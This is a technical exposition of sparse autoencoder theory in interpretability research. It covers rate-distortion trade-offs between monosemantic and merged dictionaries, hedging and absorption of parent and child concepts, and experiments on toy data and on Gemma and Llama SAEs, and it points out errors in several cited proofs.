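1. By the identity, a monosemantic SAE has R = E|S| − D. The ones that qualify have D ≤ δ, so R ≥ E|S| − δ.
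2. There are finitely many achievable distortions, so some qualifying SAE has a distortion of exactly δ. Its rate is E|S| − δ.
3. If E|S| − δ were k or less, that SAE would match D∞ within the limit. The second condition rules this out, so E|S| − δ > k.

The last step of the published proof cites the first condition but needs the second. The bound also holds for monosemantic SAEs with false firings or duplicate latents, because removing this waste lowers their rate without raising their distortion.

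The comparison in the example needs equal widths, so the merged dictionary gets a third latent that never fires. With k = 0.55, no three-latent SAE that satisfies the assumptions has a distortion below 0.10, so D∞ = 0.10. The only monosemantic TopK SAEs that do at least as well have distortions of 0.05 and 0, so δ = 0.05 and the necessary rate is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. The monosemantic SAE uses 0.30 more active latents per input than the merged one, an increase of more than half.

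Some of that increase comes from the size of the steps. If an SAE could drop just enough concepts to have a distortion of exactly 0.10, its rate would be 0.80. BatchTopK could do this during training by dropping a concept from only some inputs.

A monosemantic dictionary still needs a higher rate if the merged latent has to use a realistic encoder. Suppose the latent's encoder and decoder are both the unit vector along A + B, and all biases are zero. When A appears alone, the latent returns half of A and half of B, for a squared error of 0.5. Over all inputs, the distortion is 0.05 and the rate is 0.65. A monosemantic TopK SAE needs a rate of 0.85 for the same distortion, which is 0.20 more.

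The second condition already assumes that monosemantic SAEs can't match the best distortion within the limit k. It follows immediately that they must exceed k to match it, and the theorem adds by how much. Whether the condition holds depends on the data. For example, it fails when concepts with their own latents never occur together.

### Why the budget has to be an average

In the informal version of the theorem, Mencattini and colleagues set the budget k equal to the TopK cap K. The example shows that the theorem is false under that reading. With a cap of 1 and a width of three, an SAE with latents for A + B, C and A + B + C has the lowest possible distortion, 0.10. A monosemantic SAE has a distortion of 0.30 with a cap of 1, but can reach 0.10 with a cap of 2. Both conditions seem to hold with k = 1. The theorem would then imply that the monosemantic SAE needs a rate above 1, but its rate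 is 0.85.

If k is an average, there is no contradiction. A monosemantic SAE can reconstruct everything perfectly at a rate of 0.90, which is within an average budget of 1. The second condition therefore fails, and the theorem doesn't apply.

Confusing the average number of active latents with the cap would do little harm in a language model, because the two are equal there. Bussmann and colleagues note that a TopK SAE uses the same number of latents for every input. In the toy model, however, an absent concept gives a reading of exactly zero, so most inputs activate fewer latents than the cap allows. The number that researchers choose for BatchTopK is already an average and could be used directly as k.

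Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a related mistake in a proof about two concepts and a cap of 1. They write that the expected number of active concepts exceeds 1 if the two ever occur together. But if each is present alone on 10% of inputs and both are present on another 10%, the expected number is 0.4. The mistake doesn't undermine their argument for mixing, which relies on the cap rather than on this average.

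### What the experiments add

To see what training does in practice, Mencattini and colleagues ran two experiments on synthetic data.

The smaller experiment used an SAE with three latents and a cap of 2, initialized close to a monosemantic solution and trained on data with four concepts. During training, its latents rotated away from the concepts. This suggests that difficulty finding the monosemantic solution is not the only reason SAEs fail to reach it. However, the caption describes four orthogonal concepts in a two-dimensional space, which can hold only two orthogonal directions. If the data were two-dimensional, interference between the concepts could account for some of the rotation.

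Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran a cleaner test with five orthogonal concepts in 20 dimensions. They started a five-latent SAE at the correct solution and allowed it an average of 1.8 active latents, on data with an average of 2 active concepts. One concept was correlated with each of the others, and training mixed it into their latents. Neither interference nor a shortage of latents can explain this drift.

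In their larger experiment, Mencattini and colleagues trained many SAEs on data with 20 concepts in six dimensions and about 0.6 concepts active per sample. They varied the cap from 1 to 8 and the weight of a penalty term in the loss from 0 to 100, and repeated the runs with seven random seeds. Among the best combinations of rate, distortion and polysemanticity, lower polysemanticity came with higher distortion when the rate was more tightly limited, and with a higher rate when distortion was more tightly limited. Stricter limits on polysemanticity shifted the whole rate-distortion curve toward higher rate and distortion.

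These are the directions the theory predicts, but the sweep is a weak test of the theorems in this section because twenty directions in six dimensions can't all be orthogonal. The root-mean-square cosine between pairs is at least 0.35 in any arrangement. For comparison, in *SynthSAEBench*, a much larger benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the cosine between a concept and its closest neighbor averages about 0.15.

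With that much overlap, the identity D + R = E|S| no longer holds. If two concepts with a cosine of 0.35 are both present and each has a tied monosemantic latent, each latent activates at 1.35 instead of 1 because it also picks up part of the other concept. This makes the reconstructed vector too long, with a squared error of about 0.33 even though both latents are active. Rate and distortion then add up to about 2.33 instead of 2. Some of monosemanticity's disadvantage in the sweep may therefore come from interference rather than from concepts occurring together.

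The caps are also high for such sparse data. With an average of 0.6 active concepts, at most 30% of samples can contain two or more, and at most 7% can contain nine or more. If the concepts were independent and equally common, only 12% of samples would contain at least two and 2% at least three, so a cap of 3 or more would almost never force an SAE to leave out a concept. High caps can also cause mixing, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when they trained an SAE with an average of 18 active latents on data with 11 active concepts. Plotting only the best runs reduces this problem, but then most of the caps show little about what an SAE loses under a tight budget.

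Mencattini and colleagues also point to the staircase shape of the frontier at zero polysemanticity. A frontier drawn from a finite number of runs, with whole-number caps, would have steps even if the theorem were false. They also say that the cost grows as samples with several concepts become more likely. Testing that would require varying how often concepts occur together, but the sweep used a single data-generating process. The paper doesn't report the width of the SAEs, so readers can't calculate the distortion floor and compare it with the results.

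*SynthSAEBench* uses more realistic data, with 16,384 concepts, of which an average of 34 are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on it. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents to each reconstruct the input on their own, matched the true concepts best but reconstructed poorly. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which select latents one after another, reconstructed best but matched the concepts poorly. These results fit the idea that monosemanticity makes reconstruction worse, but they compare training methods and don't show what the best possible SAE of either kind could do. When the benchmark packed the same concepts into fewer dimensions, the matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed better but matched the true concepts less well. This suggests that they were exploiting overlaps between the concepts' directions, a source of conflict between reconstruction and monosemanticity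 that the orthogonal model leaves out.

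## When merging two concepts lowers the error

In the worked example, a merged dictionary had a lower error and a lower rate than a monosemantic one of the same width, but the example covered only one table of probabilities. Mencattini and colleagues work out which probabilities make merging lower the error, again assuming that concepts are orthogonal and latents are plain sums of concepts. They first express the error as a count.

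### The error as a count

Let S be the set of concepts present in an input and Ŝ the set in its reconstruction. As before, each concept the SAE misses adds 1 to the squared error, and so does each concept it adds by mistake:

‖x − x̂‖² = |S| + |Ŝ| − 2|S ∩ Ŝ|

Here |S ∩ Ŝ| is the number of concepts in both sets. The right-hand side is the size of the symmetric difference, S △ Ŝ, which contains the concepts that are in one set but not the other. Averaging over inputs gives

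D = E|S △ Ŝ|

If an input expresses A and B but the SAE returns B and C, the error is 2, because A is missing and C is wrongly included.

A merged latent adds all of its concepts at once, which is a problem when only some of them are present. Suppose A appears alone and the SAE has a latent for A + B. If the latent fires, the reconstruction wrongly includes B, and if it doesn't, the reconstruction lacks A. The error is 1 either way, so the SAE may as well leave the latent off, which lowers the rate.

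### Why common combinations come first

Three concepts can combine in eight ways, counting the case where none is present. An SAE with two latents can produce at most four reconstructions: nothing, the first latent, the second latent, or both. It therefore gets at least four of the eight combinations wrong, and each of those adds at least its own probability to the distortion. To keep the distortion low, the SAE should make its errors on rare combinations.

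In the A, B, C example, the four most common combinations cover 90% of inputs, so no two-latent dictionary can have a distortion below 0.10. The dictionary with latents for A + B and C reaches this minimum.

In summary, Mencattini and colleagues say that the optimal SAE reconstructs the most probable combinations. This is a good rule of thumb, but it can fail because missing a large combination adds more distortion than missing a small one. Suppose an SAE has a single latent, A appears alone on 25% of inputs, and A, B and C appear together on 20%. A latent for A reconstructs the more common case but misses two concepts in the other, so the distortion is 0.40. The distortion falls to 0.25 with a latent for A + B + C, which reconstructs only the rarer case but misses just one concept in the more common one.

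### Three concepts and two latents

Call the concepts i, j and k, and suppose the SAE has two latents. Mencattini and colleagues compare three kinds of code:

- The monosemantic code {j, k} has a latent for j and a latent for k, each active whenever its concept is present. It leaves out i.
- The merged code {i+j, k} has a latent for i + j, active only when both are present, and a latent for k.
- The fallback code {i+j, i} has the same merged latent, plus a latent for i that is active when i appears without j. It leaves out k.

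They call the merged code "hedged" and the fallback code "feature splitting". (Splitting more often refers to a broad latent that breaks up into narrower ones as SAEs get wider.)

With a cap of 2, both latents may fire on the same input. The table gives the error of five codes on each combination of concepts.

| Concepts present | {j, k} | {i+j, k} | {j+k, i} | {i+j, i} | {i+j, j} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
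| i | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| j | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| k | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| i, j | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| i, k | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| j, k | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| i, j, k | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Let p(ij) be the probability that i and j are present and k is not, with the same notation for the other rows. A code's distortion is the sum of the entries in its column, each weighted by the probability of its row.

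To compare {j, k} with {i+j, k}, we need only the four rows where they differ. The merged code saves one unit of error when i and j appear together, with or without k. It adds one unit when j appears without i, again with or without k. So the merged code has the lower error exactly when

p(ij) + p(ijk) > p(j) + p(jk)

The other columns work the same way. Compared with {j, k},

- {j+k, i} has a lower error when p(i) + p(ijk) > p(j) + p(k)
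- {i+j, i} has a lower error when p(i) + p(ij) > p(j) + p(k) + 2p(jk)
- {i+j, j} has a lower error when p(ij) > p(k) + p(ik) + p(jk).

Swapping j and k gives the conditions for {i+k, j}, {i+k, i} and {i+k, k}. The last two codes, {j+k, j} and {j+k, k}, never have a lower error than {j, k} at this cap.

The two conditions for fallback codes can never hold if {j, k} is the best monosemantic pair, as Mencattini and colleagues intend. The monosemantic code {i, j} has an error of 0 on i, on j and on the two together, and an error of 1 on every other row. Neither fallback code has a lower error on any row. So if a fallback code has a lower error than {j, k}, then {i, j} does too, and {j, k} isn't the best pair. At a cap of 2, the only advantage a fallback code can have over {i, j} is a lower rate, since it uses one latent instead of two.

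### The more-than-half rule

The left side of the condition for {i+j, k} is the probability that i and j are both present, and the right side is the probability that j is present without i. Using j's latent to represent i + j instead therefore lowers the error exactly when i is present in more than half of j's occurrences.

Before the change, the latent for j always reconstructed j correctly but never reconstructed i. Afterward, the error falls by one unit whenever the two appear together and rises by one unit whenever j appears without i.

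The same approach shows when {i+j, k} has lower distortion than every monosemantic code at a cap of 2. Its distortion is the probability that exactly one of i and j is present, while a monosemantic code's distortion is the probability of the concept it leaves out. Merging is therefore better exactly when i is present in more than half of j's occurrences, j is present in more than half of i's, and k appears more often than i and j appear apart. If k is rarer than that, it's better to keep i and j separate and leave out k.

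In the A, B, C example, each concept is present on 30% of inputs, and A and B appear together on 25%. B is thus present in five-sixths of A's occurrences. Replacing the latent for A with one for A + B gains 0.25 and loses 0.05:

| Latents | D | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| A + B and C | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Here P is the average of two values, 1/2 for the merged latent and 0 for the latent for C. The merged dictionary would look better on both axes of a sparsity-reconstruction plot.

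We can make merging stop lowering the error by having A and B occur together less often. We keep each concept at 30%, leave C unchanged, and move probability from "A and B" to "A alone" and "B alone". The monosemantic dictionary has D = 0.30 and R = 0.60 throughout, because these values depend only on how common A and C are.

| A and B together | Share of A's occurrences that include B | Merged D | Merged R |
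|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 83% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 67% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 33% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 17% | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The errors cross at 50%, as the rule predicts, but the merged dictionary uses fewer active latents there and further down the table. If A and B appear together on 10% of inputs, the merged dictionary has a distortion of 0.40 at a rate of 0.40. A monosemantic SAE with the same average rate has a distortion of at least 0.50, since its rate and distortion add up to at least 0.90. So the 50% threshold applies when both dictionaries have the same cap. If they have to match on average rate instead, merging can reduce the error even when A and B appear together much less often.

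### When only one latent may fire

A cap of 1 changes four entries in the error table. The monosemantic code {j, k} now misses one more concept when j and k appear together and when all three do. The merged codes {i+j, k} and {j+k, i} each miss one more when all three appear. The cap doesn't affect the fallback codes, because their two latents never fire together.

| Code | Lower error than {j, k} at cap 1 when |
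|---|---|
| {i+j, k} | p(ij) + p(ijk) > p(j) |
| {j+k, i} | p(i) + p(jk) + p(ijk) > p(j) + p(k) |
| {i+j, i} | p(i) + p(ij) + p(ijk) > p(j) + p(k) + p(jk) |
| {i+j, j} | p(ij) + p(ijk) > p(k) + p(ik) |
| {j+k, j} | p(jk) + p(ijk) > p(k) + p(ik) |

The paper labels the third and fourth conditions {i+j, i}. The fourth condition is correct only for {i+j, j}, where the fallback is j.

All of these conditions are easier to meet than at cap 2. For {i+j, k}, inputs with j and k but not i no longer count against merging, because the monosemantic code also gets one concept wrong on them. The last row also applies the more-than-half rule. If j is present in more than half of k's occurrences, the latent for k should become a latent for j + k, with j as the fallback. At cap 2 this change never lowered the error.

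Fallback codes can now beat the best monosemantic pair. Suppose "animal" appears alone on 20% of inputs, "animal" and "bird" appear together on 10%, and "question" appears alone on 2%. At cap 1, the best monosemantic pair is "animal" and "question", which misses every bird and has a distortion of 0.10. A fallback code with one latent for "animal" and "bird" together and another for "animal" alone misses only the questions and has a distortion of 0.02.

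At cap 2, monosemantic latents for "animal" and "bird" have the same distortion as the fallback code (0.02) but a rate of 0.40 instead of 0.30, so the fallback code is better only because of its lower rate. In both cases, the fallback code's "animal" latent is inactive when a bird is present. Researchers call this pattern absorption when they find it in trained SAEs.

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that merging and splitting can both appear in narrow SAEs as a result of minimizing error under a limit on the rate. The bird example supports this for a cap of 1. For a cap of 2, their conditions don't support it, because splitting never has the lowest error.

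### What all-or-nothing blends hide

The more-than-half rule has a threshold only because a latent must include a concept completely or not at all.

Take a single latent of length 1, with the same direction for its encoder and decoder. Let θ be the angle by which it tilts from j's direction toward i's, and suppose i never appears without j. If j appears alone, the error is sin²θ, so tilting makes it worse. If both appear, the error is 1 − sin 2θ, so tilting helps. With j alone on a share a of inputs and both present on a share b, the distortion is

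D = a sin²θ + b(1 − sin 2θ)

The slope of this curve at θ = 0 is −2b. Near zero, the harm from tilting is proportional to θ² and the benefit to θ, so a small enough tilt lowers the error no matter how rarely i appears. The error is lowest where tan 2θ = 2b/a.

Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, where i is present in only a quarter of j's occurrences. Under the more-than-half rule, the latent should stay pure, but they found the lowest loss at a partial blend. By the formula, the best latent includes i at about 30% of j's strength and has a distortion of 0.07, compared with 0.10 for the pure latent and 0.15 for an equal blend. For the single-latent SAE described earlier, which they trained on data with a = 0.20 and b = 0.05, the formula predicts that i enters at 24% of j's strength. Training gave about a quarter, even though that SAE also had biases, which the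 formula ignores.

Even for equal blends, the all-or-nothing model overstates how often two concepts must appear together for merging to lower the error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider two concepts and two latents, of which only one may fire. An equal blend has a lower error than the pure latent for a concept when the two concepts appear together more than half as often as that concept appears alone. The other concept therefore has to be present in more than a third of that concept's occurrences, rather than the half the all-or-nothing model requires. The threshold is lower because a real blended latent still fires at partial strength when the concept appears alone, which halves the error, whereas the all-or-nothing model assumes no reduction.

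Another proof covers any number of orthogonal concepts. Suppose the SAE has a pure latent for every concept, no biases and a cap of K active latents. If some inputs contain more than K concepts, the cap cuts off at least one concept that is present while latents for others fire. Tilting one of those latents slightly toward the missing concept lowers the average error, because the gain is proportional to the tilt and the harm on all other inputs is proportional to its square. So the monosemantic dictionary isn't even a local minimum, and gradient descent will move away from it. The proof assumes that concepts vary continuously in strength, so that ties for the last place under the cap essentially never occur.

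Each of these partial blends adds little to P. The best latent in the example with a = 0.3 contributes 0.08, compared with 0.5 for an equal blend. But there may be many such blends, because the argument applies to every pair of concepts where the cap sometimes cuts off one concept while the other's latent fires.

### Larger numbers of concepts

Mencattini and colleagues write that their conclusion "generalizes to arbitrary size", but they don't prove it. One part is easy to extend. If the cap is so high that it never matters, the SAE reconstructs each concept independently of the latents for other concepts. So replacing a latent for j with one for i + j, where i has no latent, changes the error by the same amount however many other concepts there are. The more-than-half rule still determines when this swap lowers the error.

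Finding the best dictionary is much harder. Three concepts allow seven latents and 21 pairs of different latents, and the codes in the paper cover only 12 of those pairs. With 20 concepts, there are over a million possible latents.

The nine missing pairs matter even in the three-concept model. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that the best way to represent "pet", "dog" and "cat" with two latents is to use one for pet + dog and one for pet + cat. Suppose 20% of inputs contain a pet dog and another 20% a pet cat. These two merged latents then reconstruct everything at a rate of 0.40, while every code on Mencattini and colleagues' list has a distortion of at least 0.20. Mencattini and colleagues say that three concepts are few enough to enumerate all the competing codes, but their list omits the best code in this case.

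By contrast, Peng and colleagues prove that, for larger dictionaries, an SAE with too few latents still recovers the most common concepts. They illustrate the intuition with someone who sees a tree next to a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which would also require a word for "no sidewalk".

The theorem assumes that, for any two concepts, each appears without the other at least some fixed share of the time, and that the number of latents allowed per input matches the number of concepts present. Let T be the combined probability of the concepts that don't fit in the dictionary, which are all but the m most common. Any dictionary whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers every concept whose probability is at least a certain multiple of T.

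This is compatible with merging in the three-concept model. If i has no latent, it can be present in more than half of j's occurrences only if it is more than half as common as j. A concept more than twice as common as the left-out one therefore can't be merged with it. In the A, B, C example the concepts are equally common, so the theorem doesn't rule out merging. Nor does it guarantee the recovery of many concepts in large dictionaries. If the probability of a concept falls with the square of its rank, the theorem guarantees only about √m recovered concepts, up to a constant, although Peng and colleagues recovered far more in simulations.

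They also trained SAEs of many widths on two text-embedding models. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 70% of the decoder directions had a match, defined as a cosine of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE up to a width of 131,072. These matches are weak evidence against merging, because an equal blend of two orthogonal concepts has a cosine of 0.707 with each and would also count as a match.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a condition that any optimal dictionary must meet, whatever process produced the data. He replaces the cap with an L1 penalty and assumes a perfect encoder. For two concepts that are either present or absent and have orthogonal directions, the condition requires that among the inputs where one latent is inactive, the other is active on some and inactive on others. Two concepts that appear together 90% of the time can meet this condition,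 but "dog" and "labrador" can't, because the "labrador" latent is never active when the "dog" latent is inactive. This suggests that frequent co-occurrence leads to merging mainly when latents are scarce or a cap cuts some off, while strict hierarchies cause problems even without those limits. A dictionary that meets the condition may still not be optimal.

Hierarchical concepts also get mixed when the more specific one has no latent. Dorrell shows that if an optimal dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the "dog" latent must include some of the "labrador" direction. As with the partial blends above, this doesn't require meeting a more-than-half threshold.

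All of these results describe optimal dictionaries, not trained ones. Dorrell tested an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, using the kind of text the SAE was trained on, and found no violations of his pairwise condition among 3,700 latents. Plascencia (2026) got a much less encouraging result in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. He trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with 256 concepts in 64 dimensions, including some pairs where one concept appears only when the other does. For a single such pair, an earlier proof shows that the best dictionary has one latent for the general concept and one for the sum of both, as in the fallback code. None of the 200 SAEs had a latent that met his definition of a merge, and none recovered all the concepts. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common optimizer, gave the same result, though about a third of them had only 128 latents,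 too few to give each concept its own.

The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of their latents did not point along a single concept or a simple sum of concepts. In the 200 main runs, between about 75 and 125 latents were active on a typical input, while the data contained only four to eight concepts at a time. With a limit this loose, there is little need to merge concepts, so the experiment doesn't test the inequalities for a cap of 1 or 2. But it shows that an SAE can be badly polysemantic without any of the simple merged latents that the three-concept model predicts.

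## How width decides which kind of mixing appears

Some concepts, such as "bird", appear only together with a more general one, such as "animal". Researchers call the specific concept the child and the general one the parent. How an SAE mixes the two depends on whether it has a latent for each. An SAE with a latent for "animal" but none for "bird" can lower its error by adding a little of the "bird" direction to the "animal" latent, which is called hedging. An SAE with both latents can lower its rate by adding the whole "animal" direction to the "bird" latent and keeping the "animal" latent inactive whenever there is a bird, which is called absorption. A wider SAE has latents for more of the children, so widening an SAE tends to replace hedging with absorption.

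### One latent for two concepts

To isolate hedging, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with a single latent on data with two concepts, A and B. The concept directions were random orthogonal unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. A was always present on 25% of inputs, and only the rule for when B was present changed between experiments.

| How B relates to A | B's frequency when A is present | B's frequency when A is absent | What the latent learned |
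|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | A only |
| Child of A | 20% | 0% | A plus some B |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | A plus some B, or A only under a strong L1 penalty |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | A minus some B |

The decoder bias took up B when A and B were independent. When B was a child of A, the latent included B at about a quarter of A's strength, and the encoder and decoder contained B in roughly the same proportion.

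The negative component in the last row also lowers the error. The decoder bias adds a constant amount of B to every reconstruction, which is too much when A is present, because B is rarer then. A latent that subtracts some B whenever A is present corrects for this.

An L1 penalty prevented hedging only when the concepts were positively correlated. The latent still mixed them at a penalty weight of 0.001, but learned A alone at 0.1. In that experiment, B appears without A on 7.5% of inputs, and a latent whose encoder contains some B also fires on those inputs, which adds to the penalty. A stronger penalty doesn't help when the concepts are parent and child, because the child never appears without its parent, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire more often. It also doesn't help with negative correlation, because the encoder then contains a negative amount of B, so B alone can't activate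 the latent.

With a second latent, the SAE recovered both correlated concepts exactly, whether the correlation was positive or negative, even at the weak L1 penalty that had allowed hedging before. This shows that the shortage of latents caused the mixing. When the concepts are a parent and child, however, adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

### Why the best single latent is a blend

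For a latent with tied weights and no bias, the previous section showed how to find the best blend of a parent and child from an angle. A more general method finds the best blend of any number of orthogonal concepts.

Let w be the latent's direction, with length 1. As long as no reading is negative, ReLU changes nothing, and the reconstruction is the projection of x onto w. The squared error on one input is then ‖x‖² − (w·x)². Averaging over inputs gives

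D = E|S| − wᵀMw

Here M is the co-occurrence matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that concepts i and j are both present, so the diagonal contains the frequencies of the individual concepts. E|S| doesn't depend on the latent, so distortion is lowest when w maximizes wᵀMw. This w is the top eigenvector of M, the direction that M stretches most.

In the example from the previous section, the parent appears alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on 10%. The rows of M are (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1). Multiplying M by (1, 0.303) gives (0.430, 0.130), which is 0.430 times the original vector, so (1, 0.303) is the eigenvector, with eigenvalue 0.430. As before, the best latent contains about 0.30 parts child to 1 part parent, and its distortion is 0.50 − 0.43 = 0.07. If the parent and child never appeared together, the off-diagonal entries would be 0 and the best latent would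 be the pure parent.

Chanin and colleagues also plotted the loss with the two probabilities swapped, so that the parent appeared alone on 10% of inputs and with its child on 30%. The best latent then contains the child at 85% of the parent's strength. In both cases, they found that an L1 weight of 0.1 did not move the minimum. The exact calculation agrees closely, with the penalty raising the child's share from 0.303 to 0.306 in the first case.

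### Hedging degree in language models

Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so researchers can't check directly whether a latent contains part of a missing one. Chanin and colleagues instead tested what happens when the SAE gets more latents. If an old latent had been covering for a missing concept, and a new latent takes over that concept, training should remove it from the old latent. Their measure, hedging degree, works as follows:

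1. Train an SAE on 250 million tokens of text.
2. Make two copies and add 64 new latents to one of them. Train both copies on the same further 250 million tokens.
3. For each original latent, take the difference between its decoder directions in the two copies. Measure how much of this difference lies in the space spanned by the 64 new decoder directions.
4. Subtract the same measurement for 64 random directions, and average over the original latents.

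The measure uses only decoder directions because absorption changes a parent latent's encoder but not its decoder.

They measured hedging degree in SAEs trained on Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b, two small open models, with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging degree fell steeply as width increased and was especially high at 4,096 latents and below, but it did not reach zero in any SAE. The number of active latents mattered much less, although BatchTopK SAEs hedged somewhat more when very few latents were active. The layer made little difference. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than SAEs with an L1 penalty, perhaps because the penalty discourages mixing positively correlated concepts, as it did in the toy experiment.

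In a case study, researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent fired on links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The existing latent whose component in the new latent's direction shrank most fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used in links to CSS files and other resources. The toy model predicts this kind of parent and child.

Hedging degree scores are harder to interpret because they keep rising with the number of added latents until about 250, so a score is only meaningful when compared with others that used the same number. Adding 64 latents also widens the narrowest SAE by half but the widest by only 0.1%, so the wide SAEs may score low partly because the new latents supply so few of their missing concepts.

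The random baseline may also be too easy to beat. New latents tend to point in directions where activations vary a lot, and ordinary training noise probably moves the old latents in those directions too, which would produce a positive score even without hedging. The small positive scores of the widest SAEs are therefore weak evidence of hedging, though the case study makes it plausible that some hedging remains in them.

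### When parent and child each have a latent

Suppose a parent appears alone on 20% of inputs and with its child on another 5%, and the SAE has two latents. It can reconstruct everything exactly in two ways:

| Latents | R | D | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, and child | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent without child, and parent + child | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The monosemantic dictionary uses one latent when the parent appears alone and two when the child is present, so its rate is 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30. The absorbing dictionary uses one latent in either case, so its rate is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. Its P is also 0.25, the average of 0 for the parent's decoder direction and 1/2 for the merged one. The absorbing dictionary is the fallback code from the three-concept model. Mencattini and colleagues call this code feature splitting.

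P would show the same amount of mixing in the encoder. The parent latent needs an encoder direction such as "parent minus child" to stay inactive when the child is present, and this direction contributes 1/2. The other latent can simply detect the child. Adding the encoder and decoder scores, as Mencattini and colleagues do for a whole SAE, gives 0.50.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that an L1 penalty favors this change at every step along the way. Let v_p and v_c be the directions of the parent and child, and let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The weights are

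parent latent: encoder v_p − δv_c, decoder v_p

child latent: encoder v_c, decoder v_c + δv_p

- When the parent appears alone, the readings are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is v_p.
- When both appear, the readings are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is (1 − δ)v_p + v_c + δv_p = v_p + v_c.

The error is zero for every δ. The unweighted L1 penalty is 0.20 + 0.05 × (2 − δ) = 0.30 − 0.05δ, so it falls steadily as absorption increases. The average number of active latents stays at 0.30 until δ reaches 1, then drops to 0.25.

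The proof somewhat overstates the saving because it lets the child latent's decoder vector grow longer than 1. In an SAE that fixes this length at 1, the child latent has to fire more strongly, reaching an activation of √2 at full absorption. The L1 penalty still falls at every step, but to 0.27 instead of 0.25.

Training produced the same result. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four orthogonal concepts, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the concepts were independent, each latent learned a different one. When one of the rarer concepts appeared only with the common one, as in the table above, the SAE learned the absorbing dictionary for that pair and still represented the other two correctly. The SAE had as many latents as concepts, so a shortage of latents can't explain the mixing.

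Absorption was only partial when the parent varied in strength. In one sample with both concepts present, the parent latent's activation was 0.22 when the parent had a strength of 1.00. It fell to 0.12 at a strength of 0.90 and to 0 at 0.75. These numbers fit the proof with δ at about 0.78. The child latent always supplies 0.78 of the parent's direction, and the parent latent supplies whatever is left. Someone who looked only at the parent latent would conclude that the parent was nearly or entirely absent.

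Absorption can also occur when the hierarchy is imperfect. When the parent was absent from 5% of the child's appearances, the parent latent's activation still dropped to 0.67 when both were present. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (2024) adds that absorption in such cases depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty.

BatchTopK SAEs also show absorption, even though they have no L1 penalty. Another experiment by Chanin and colleagues used 12 concepts. The parent was present on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and the other ten independently on 15% each. Inputs therefore contained 2.14 concepts on average, but the SAE could use only two latents per input. With full absorption, the SAE needs only 1.90 latents per input on average, so it can represent every concept within that limit. Absorption here lowers the error as well as the rate.

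Dorrell's condition for optimal dictionaries rules out separate latents for "dog" and "labrador" but allows absorption. An SAE can meet the condition with a latent for each breed, or with one latent for "labrador" and another for "dog other than a labrador", which is absorption. In both cases the latents never fire together. He therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the above".

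*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that when features form a hierarchy, absorbing patterns can be partial minima of the loss, meaning that adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce the loss. This would help explain why careful training doesn't get rid of absorption. The paper's definition of a hierarchy is stricter than the one above, since the parent is present only when at least one of its children is.

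### The first-letter experiments

To look for absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues needed a parent concept whose presence is easy to check, so they chose the first letter of a word. "Starts with S", for example, is a parent of "short", "snake" and every other word that begins with S.

They gave Gemma 2 2B a word and had it complete a sentence stating the word's first letter. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labeled examples, on the activations at that word. They then compared the probes with latents in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of open SAEs, at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000. For each letter, one or a few latents stood out as pointing in nearly the same direction as the probe, but no SAE classified first letters as well as the probes did.

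In one layer 3 SAE, for example, latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines how often a classifier is right when it fires with what share of the true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) Yet it doesn't fire on the word "short", even though the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its cosine similarity with the "starts with S" probe is 0.12, only about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

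A cosine of 0.12 could be a coincidence, so they tested whether the model uses this component. They switched off each latent separately and measured how far the score of the correct letter fell relative to the average of the other letters. Switching off latent 1085, the "short" latent, had by far the largest effect. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. So the model was getting the information that "short" begins with S from the "short" latent.

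To count such cases, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents for the letter. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than any other latent's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classified correctly.

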